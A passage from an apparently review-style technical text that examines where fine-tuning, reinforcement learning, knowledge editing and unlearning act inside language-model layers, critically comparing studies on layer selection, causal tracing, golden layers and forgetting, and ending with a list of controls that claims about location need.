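The experiments so far mostly trained models on fixed texts or worked answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained one layer at a time in this way and compared the gain with that from training the whole model. If $S_0$ is the score before training, $S_\ell$ the score after training only layer $\ell$, and $S_{\text{all}}$ the score after training everything, the layer's contribution is

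$$c_\ell = \frac{S_\ell - S_0}{S_{\text{all}} - S_0}.$$

For example, if full training raises a score from 40 to 60 and training one layer raises it to 58, that layer's contribution is 0.9.

Across seven Qwen models, training a single layer could recover most of the gain from training all of them, and sometimes exceed it. The best layers were in the middle, and those near either end contributed much less. The ranking of layers was similar across maths, code and agent tasks, and across three reinforcement learning algorithms. This is the broadest evidence here that the middle layers are special, but it is about where a model can learn. Each layer's contribution is calculated from the skill being trained, so it doesn't show whether the model's other skills survived.

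The best layer to train alone isn't always in the middle. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) tested models that control robots from images and instructions. In the part of the model that produces the robot's actions, training any one of layers 13 to 16 gave similarly good results, and the last layer is number 17. The researchers chose layer 14 for their later experiments.

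Other studies of reinforcement learning also point to the middle layers of Qwen models, though they measured different things. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked activations during training with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations changed most around layer 12 of 28 and stayed fairly stable in the early and late layers.

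*Learning to Foresee* (2026) found instead that reinforcement learning changed the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base more in the bottom and top layers than in the middle. But when the researchers intervened on one window of layers at a time in a model trained by distillation, the middle windows produced the largest gains in maths.

Gradient size can also be a poor guide to which layers need capacity. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) tested whether LoRA works better with more capacity in layers that have large gradients and less in the others. Earlier research on supervised fine-tuning had found that the top 30% of layers carried over 80% of the gradient signal. With GRPO, the top 30% carried only 35.7%, close to the 30% that an even spread would give. Reducing the rank of the LoRA matrices from 32 to 20 in the low-gradient layers lowered test accuracy but did not change the reward during training.

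This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that training one layer is enough. A layer trained alone has to do all the adapting, while in ordinary training the layers adapt together and become dependent on each other. A middle layer could therefore be enough by itself even if full training doesn't put the skill there.

### Freezing a third of a vision-language model

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) measured both old and new skills after training a model by reinforcement learning with one third of its layers frozen. The model handles images and text, and had already had supervised training. The table gives three of their scores, in per cent. The middle column counts problems that the model solves both from an image and from a written description of it.

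| Layers frozen | Vision | Image and description | Text-only reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| None | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early third | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle third | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late third | 30 | 27 | 34 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, training any two thirds of the network was enough to learn the reasoning skill. With the late third frozen, text-only reasoning rose from 26 to 34, the same as with nothing frozen, and freezing the middle third led to the highest reasoning score. These figures don't support their conclusion that changes in the middle and late layers are necessary for the gains, or their description of a pronounced drop in reasoning when the late layers are frozen.

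The vision scores are better evidence about retention. They barely changed when reinforcement learning could adjust every layer, but fell by nine points when it could adjust only the early and late layers, not the middle third. This restriction may have damaged a skill the model already had.

However, each condition has only one score, and the vision score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the real image and wrongly with a black one. The score can therefore fall because the model has become better at answering without the image.

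In three pairs of models, Li and colleagues also copied thirds of the network from a model trained with reinforcement learning into its supervised predecessor. Copying the middle and late thirds together raised text-only reasoning scores by 1 to 4 points in all three pairs, which they take as evidence that those layers carry the improvement. But copying the early and middle thirds together did almost as well, with gains of 0 to 4 points. Both combinations include the middle third, yet copying that third alone lowered the score by 4 points in one pair. Copying the early third alone raised the score by 19 points in one pair and lowered it by 5 in another. These results are too inconsistent to assign reasoning to any third of the network.

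### Learning rate, starting point and subject

Most of these experiments compared layers under a single training recipe. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) instead varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update). They measured retention of nine older skills, including maths, code, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

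When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but kept its score on older skills 9.27 points higher. Training on chemistry questions gave a similar result. The settings that were best for chemistry alone gained 36.8 points on chemistry and lost 8.5 on the older skills, while settings chosen for both gained 34.6 and lost 1.4. A 14B model showed the same general pattern.

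The layer studies therefore need a stronger baseline. Pang and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA and the selective version for the same number of epochs and at the same rank, but they don't report how ordinary LoRA performs with a learning rate tuned for retention. That tuning might close much of the gap between the two methods. Joshi and colleagues didn't test LoRA or compare different layers, so their results can't show whether choosing layers would still help after such tuning.

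They also found that the distance the weights moved did not distinguish runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others under any of three norms. The size of weight changes is therefore a doubtful guide to forgetting, although a measure of the overall change could miss a harmful change in a few layers.

Most of the losses were on tests where the model had to write an answer, such as those for code, maths and following instructions. Multiple-choice scores were fairly stable, much as they were when Shrestha and colleagues pruned layers. A study that measures retention only by multiple choice could therefore miss much of the damage.

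Changing the starting values of the LoRA matrices can preserve common sense about as well as choosing which layers to train. PiSSA, a version of LoRA, starts the matrices from the strongest directions in the original weights. When Pang and colleagues used it on every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the model scored 66.2 in maths and 59.0 in common sense, compared with 66.9 and 58.1 for selective LoRA. Using PiSSA only on the selected layers scored higher on both, at 67.6 and 64.7, so the two approaches seem to complement each other.

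The subject a model is trained on next can matter more than the choice of layers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 43.8 in common sense after ordinary LoRA training on maths, but 64.7 after training on code, which is higher than before any fine-tuning. The 20.9-point difference is larger than the 14.3 points that layer selection saved after maths training, although the code run also used LoRA matrices of half the rank. Mistral-7B, by contrast, fell from 64.4 to about 37 after training on either subject.

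Joshi and colleagues found differences between subjects even after tuning. With losses on older skills limited to 2 points, Qwen2.5-7B could gain 34.6 points in chemistry and 25.1 in tool use, but only 7.3 on questions from the American bar exam. When the gain on the bar exam questions was raised to 23.3 points, the model lost 9.9 points on older skills.

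## Whether the place where a skill can be read is the place where it is stored

A layer can be a good one to train even if it doesn't store the skill that the training adds. Researchers often overlook this when they measure a signal at every layer, such as probe accuracy or gradient size, find that it peaks at, say, layer 18, and conclude that the skill is stored there.

A probe can mislead researchers about where a skill is stored by reading an answer that a lower layer worked out, or information that the model never uses. For example, suppose a hidden activation has two entries and the model's output depends only on the first. A probe could read some feature perfectly from the second entry, but deleting that entry wouldn't change any prediction.

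Gradients mislead for a different reason. A large gradient marks a layer where a small change has a big effect on the output, which is little evidence of how much that layer contributes. Take a model with two layers of one weight each, so that its output is $y = w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 0.1$ and $x = 1$. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so both are equally necessary. But the gradient is 0.1 for $w_1$ and 10 for $w_2$, which is 100 times larger. Raising the output from 1 to 1.1 therefore requires adding 1 to $w_1$ but only 0.01 to $w_2$.

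### Finding a fact and then editing it

Hase and colleagues tested the inference on facts. They started from causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues had used in 2022 to locate facts in a network:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In this example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
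3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, the tracing effect there is 0.5.

On average, the largest effects were in early to middle feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues therefore built their editing method, ROME, to change a fact by adjusting one feed-forward matrix in that range. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

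If facts are stored where causal tracing locates them, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing locates near layer 6. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They replaced each fact with a false one and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still achieved 99% of the largest possible rise on average.

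They also tried to predict edit success across nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation. The tracing effect explained 1.6% by itself and added only 0.1% once the layer was accounted for.

The 94.7% figure is weaker evidence than the results of their other experiments. Average edit success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from poor results at the last layer. Little variation was also left for tracing to explain. The other experiments used three more editing methods and four more editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Edit success varied more in these experiments, and the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%, even when the researchers designed the editing problem to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

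Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers usually ruins the model. They studied only short factual statements in two older models, so the result may not carry over to a skill like arithmetic.

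The finding also weakens a common test of claims about location, in which researchers change a component and check whether the behaviour changes. If an edit works almost anywhere, a successful edit at the predicted layer is no evidence for the prediction.

### Layers that are easy to edit

Gradients might show which layer to edit if tracing can't. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) first checked whether each fact needs its own layer. They edited facts from five datasets in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, trying every layer. One fixed layer, which they call a golden layer, usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each individual fact, though the difference was statistically significant in most cases.

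To find it without trying every layer, they compute two gradients for each fact at each layer. One is for the old answer, $g_\ell$, and the other is for the new answer, $g'_\ell$. They score the layer by the dot product

$$\phi_\ell = g_\ell \cdot g'_\ell,$$

add up the scores over a small sample of facts, and choose the layer with the highest total, after excluding layers with extreme values.

Their own justification for the score shows what it measures. To lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount $\delta$, the weights in layer $\ell$ have to move by at least $\delta/\lVert g'_\ell\rVert$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so if $G$ is the largest $\lVert g_\ell\rVert$ in any layer, this smallest sufficient move is at most

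$$\frac{\delta\, G}{\phi_\ell}.$$

A high score therefore guarantees that a small change to a golden layer is enough, as it is for the weight of 0.1 in the two-layer example.

The score is also an odd measure of where the old fact is stored. By the first-order formula for forgetting, a positive dot product means a step towards the new answer also lowers the loss on the old one. Some of that agreement may come from the prompt, which both examples share. Either way, a high score doesn't identify a layer where learning the new answer would make the model forget the old one.

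The table shows results in per cent on ZSRE, a set of factual questions. "Paraphrase" is accuracy on a reworded question, and "Unrelated" is how often the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

| Model | How the layer was chosen | New answer | Paraphrase | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random (average of three) | 85.4 | 59.2 | 97.0 |
| | Causal tracing | 96.7 | 74.7 | 96.1 |
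| | Gradients | 98.5 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random (average of three) | 95.8 | 81.2 | 98.9 |
| | Causal tracing | 95.9 | 88.6 | 99.2 |
| | Gradients | 96.3 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Random (average of three) | 82.0 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| | Causal tracing | 85.8 | 70.4 | 94.2 |
| | Gradients | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 |

In LLaMA2-7B, editing random layers produced the new answer almost as well as editing the chosen layer, much as Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J. The choice of layer mattered more for paraphrases, and in the other two models it also mattered for the new answer. The gradient method had a clear advantage in Gemma, but editing the layer it chose changed unrelated answers far more often than editing the layer chosen by tracing, and slightly more often than editing random layers. This result goes against Datta and colleagues' argument that smaller changes to the weights should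 protect unrelated knowledge.

Across editing methods and datasets, the gradient method's overall score on GPT-2 XL averaged 1.94% higher than tracing's. On WikiRecent, a set of recent facts, tracing did slightly better than the gradient method in LLaMA2-7B, and SaLEM, an older gradient-based method, did better in GPT-2 XL. SaLEM was usually well behind on the other datasets, so the result depends heavily on how one uses the gradient.

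Datta and colleagues offer a useful way to find a layer that edits well and takes less computation to identify, but this is a different problem from the one Hase and colleagues raised. Their results are consistent with the earlier finding that a fixed layer is a better guide than tracing, but they don't show that facts are stored in the golden layers. The best layer for editing in a new answer in LLaMA2-7B ranged from layer 4 to layer 19, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, layer 3 scored 98.9% and layer 12 scored 99.2%, a gap too small to suggest that the model stores those facts in layer 12.

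### Skills that are hidden and skills that are gone

Unlike an edit, which replaces one answer on purpose, fine-tuning can hide old answers by accident. To create a clear case of this, Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. Answers about group A came from one half of a list (of cities, for example), and answers about group B came from the other half. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

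Recall of the facts about group A collapsed almost at once. It then partly recovered, although the model never saw those facts again, and later declined slowly. A researcher who tested the model only right after the collapse would have concluded that the facts were gone.

They trace the collapse to a shift that all the old representations share. Suppose the model scores Boston, the right city, at 5, Chicago at 3, and Paris, which is in the other half of the list, at 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every city in Paris's half, Paris now scores highest, at 6. But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the model still holds the fact about this person. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with them too, and training partly reverses it. The lasting decline comes from smaller changes that differ from fact to fact and keep building up.

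To test this, they split the change in the model's scores into a part shared by all the old facts about an attribute and a part specific to each fact. Subtracting the shared part removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Keeping only the shared part produced a shallower collapse and a recovery.

The experiment is also relevant to the dispute over gradients and activations. In a simplified version of the model, the shift in an old fact's hidden state is a sum over the new facts, where each term is the similarity of two activations multiplied by the new fact's error. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both halves of the list, the errors largely cancelled and the collapse disappeared, although the inputs were as similar as before. Based on activation similarity alone, we would expect the same forgetting in both cases. This is some of the clearest evidence that the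 error factor matters for retention, although the researchers didn't use gradients to predict which facts the model would retain.

They found a similar collapse in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. When they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they used facts about real products, recall collapsed and didn't recover on its own. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing, and the results held over three seeds. The repair changed every weight matrix in the transformer layers, so it doesn't suggest that a change in one layer had blocked recall. They also tested only one pretrained model, and a fairly small one.

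Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe the difference between hidden and lost skills in terms of features. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a curved edge, that a layer represents as a direction in its activations. Further training can rotate that direction, weaken the feature's representation, or make it overlap with those of other features. After a rotation, later layers that still use the old direction don't detect the feature correctly, but retraining them can fix this. If the representation has weakened or overlaps with others, the layer carries less usable information about the feature, and later layers can't recover what is missing.

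They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature $i$, with vector $v_i$, by its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(v_i\cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i\cdot v_j)^2}.$$

In a layer with two features, each feature has a capacity of 1 if their vectors are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, each feature has a capacity of 0.8. If one vector then shrinks to half its length, the capacity of its feature falls to 0.5.

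This account makes it harder to say where forgetting happens. A feature's direction at layer 20 depends on every layer below it, so a change at layer 5 can weaken a feature that researchers notice only at layer 20.

Masip and colleagues applied the idea to a small image model that learned five tasks in turn, using four seeds. They rebuilt the readout for each old task from the current positions of its features. Accuracy recovered for the first task but barely improved for the others, so most of the loss seemed to come from fading. Features in the last layer lost capacity, while those in the earlier layers they checked gained some. Palit and colleagues, by contrast, found mostly hidden knowledge at the lowest point of the collapse. Because one study used facts in text and the other used small images, we can't tell which result is more typical of a language model's skills.

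### Knowledge that stays after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private details, while keeping the rest. It is a useful test because researchers know which knowledge should be missing. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge absent from a model's answers was often still readable from its hidden activations. This held across several layers, three standard benchmarks and several unlearning methods.

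Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that activations can contain a lot of information that has almost no effect on the model's answers. This can happen when the model's last matrix is almost insensitive to the direction in the activation that carries the information. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and the evidence that it does happen comes from the experiments. How much they could read from the activations also depended on the kind of probe, and some of what a flexible probe appears to read may come from the probe itself.

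A model may not be able to use knowledge that can be read from its activations. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested use more directly. They took activations from a model that had been made to unlearn some material, placed them into the original model, and checked whether the original could still produce the answer. For comparison, they did the same with activations from a model that had never seen the material. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the activations help no more than those from the model that never saw the material.

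They compared this causal test with other measures on 60 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, half of which had learned a set of facts about invented authors. The table shows how well each measure separated the two halves, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Causal test with activations | 0.971 |
| Reading activations through the model's own output matrix | 0.927 |
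| Sensitivity of the weights, based on Fisher scores | 0.712 |
| Overall similarity of activations | 0.648 |

This is a rare comparison of gradients and activations as ways to tell whether a model has particular knowledge. Squared gradients (Fisher scores) did only slightly better than a crude comparison of activations, and far worse than the two measures that read the answer from activations. A method that kept the gradient's direction, which Fisher scores discard, might have done better. The test also used only one benchmark.

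Simple readouts can also miss knowledge that is still present. For one fact in an unlearned model, reading the activations through the output matrix gave an erasure score of 0.801, which suggests that most of the knowledge had gone, but the causal test gave only 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had changed the form of the activations, so the fixed output matrix could no longer read them at the middle layers, although the original model's remaining layers could still use them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the knowledge.

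Large gradients can also be a misleading sign of where knowledge is stored. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured each layer's "knowledge density" by the average size of its gradient on the material to be removed. The measure rose sharply in the last two layers, but the researchers report, without giving figures, that training only those layers worked poorly. They suspect that the gradients are large there because those layers produce the output, and they exclude them from their method.

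Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing blocks of layers. Choosing blocks near the output barely reduced the model's accuracy on the unwanted material, and choosing blocks near the input reduced it slightly. Using all the blocks equally did a little better, and choosing by gradient size worked best. They take this as confirmation that gradient size measures where the knowledge is. But the method also used a rule that overrides the gradients where they are largest. In the standard setup, the method selects six of the eight blocks, so it hardly narrows down the location.

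### Controls that a claim about location needs

Each of these controls catches an error that appears somewhere in the research on where skills are.

- **Random layers, equal in number to the chosen ones.** Without them, researchers can credit a location with an effect that almost any layer would have had. Random layers in LLaMA2-7B took new answers nearly as well as the golden one. Random layers also gave most of the protection in Pang and colleagues' test on Llama-3.2-3B.
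- **Equal update size.** A layer may seem important only because training changed it more. Billa checked for this with equal steps. Palit and colleagues used the same idea when they compared the direction they removed with a random one of equal size.
- **Several seeds and model families.** Some layer always comes out on top. If all 32 layers of a model were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about one point, the best layer would still appear about two points above average. Repeating the experiment with new seeds exposes this kind of luck. Other model families show whether a real peak is a quirk of one design, as it may be for the Counterfact dataset, where the best layer for taking a new answer was 4 in LLaMA2-7B and 35 in Gemma.
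- **Unrelated skills.** These reveal layers and heads that the whole model depends on. Anyone who tested only maths could mistake Bair and colleagues' universal heads for maths heads. Testing unrelated skills also reveals side effects, such as the changed answers in Gemma.
- **Sufficiency and necessity.** To test necessity, researchers remove the component and see whether the skill fails. That alone can't separate a layer that adds two numbers from one that fetches them. To test sufficiency, they keep or copy only that component and see whether the skill works. That alone can't show that the location is unique, since Panigrahi and colleagues found two almost separate sets of weights that each carried most of the same skill. Palit and colleagues ran both tests on the shared shift, by removing it and by keeping nothing else.
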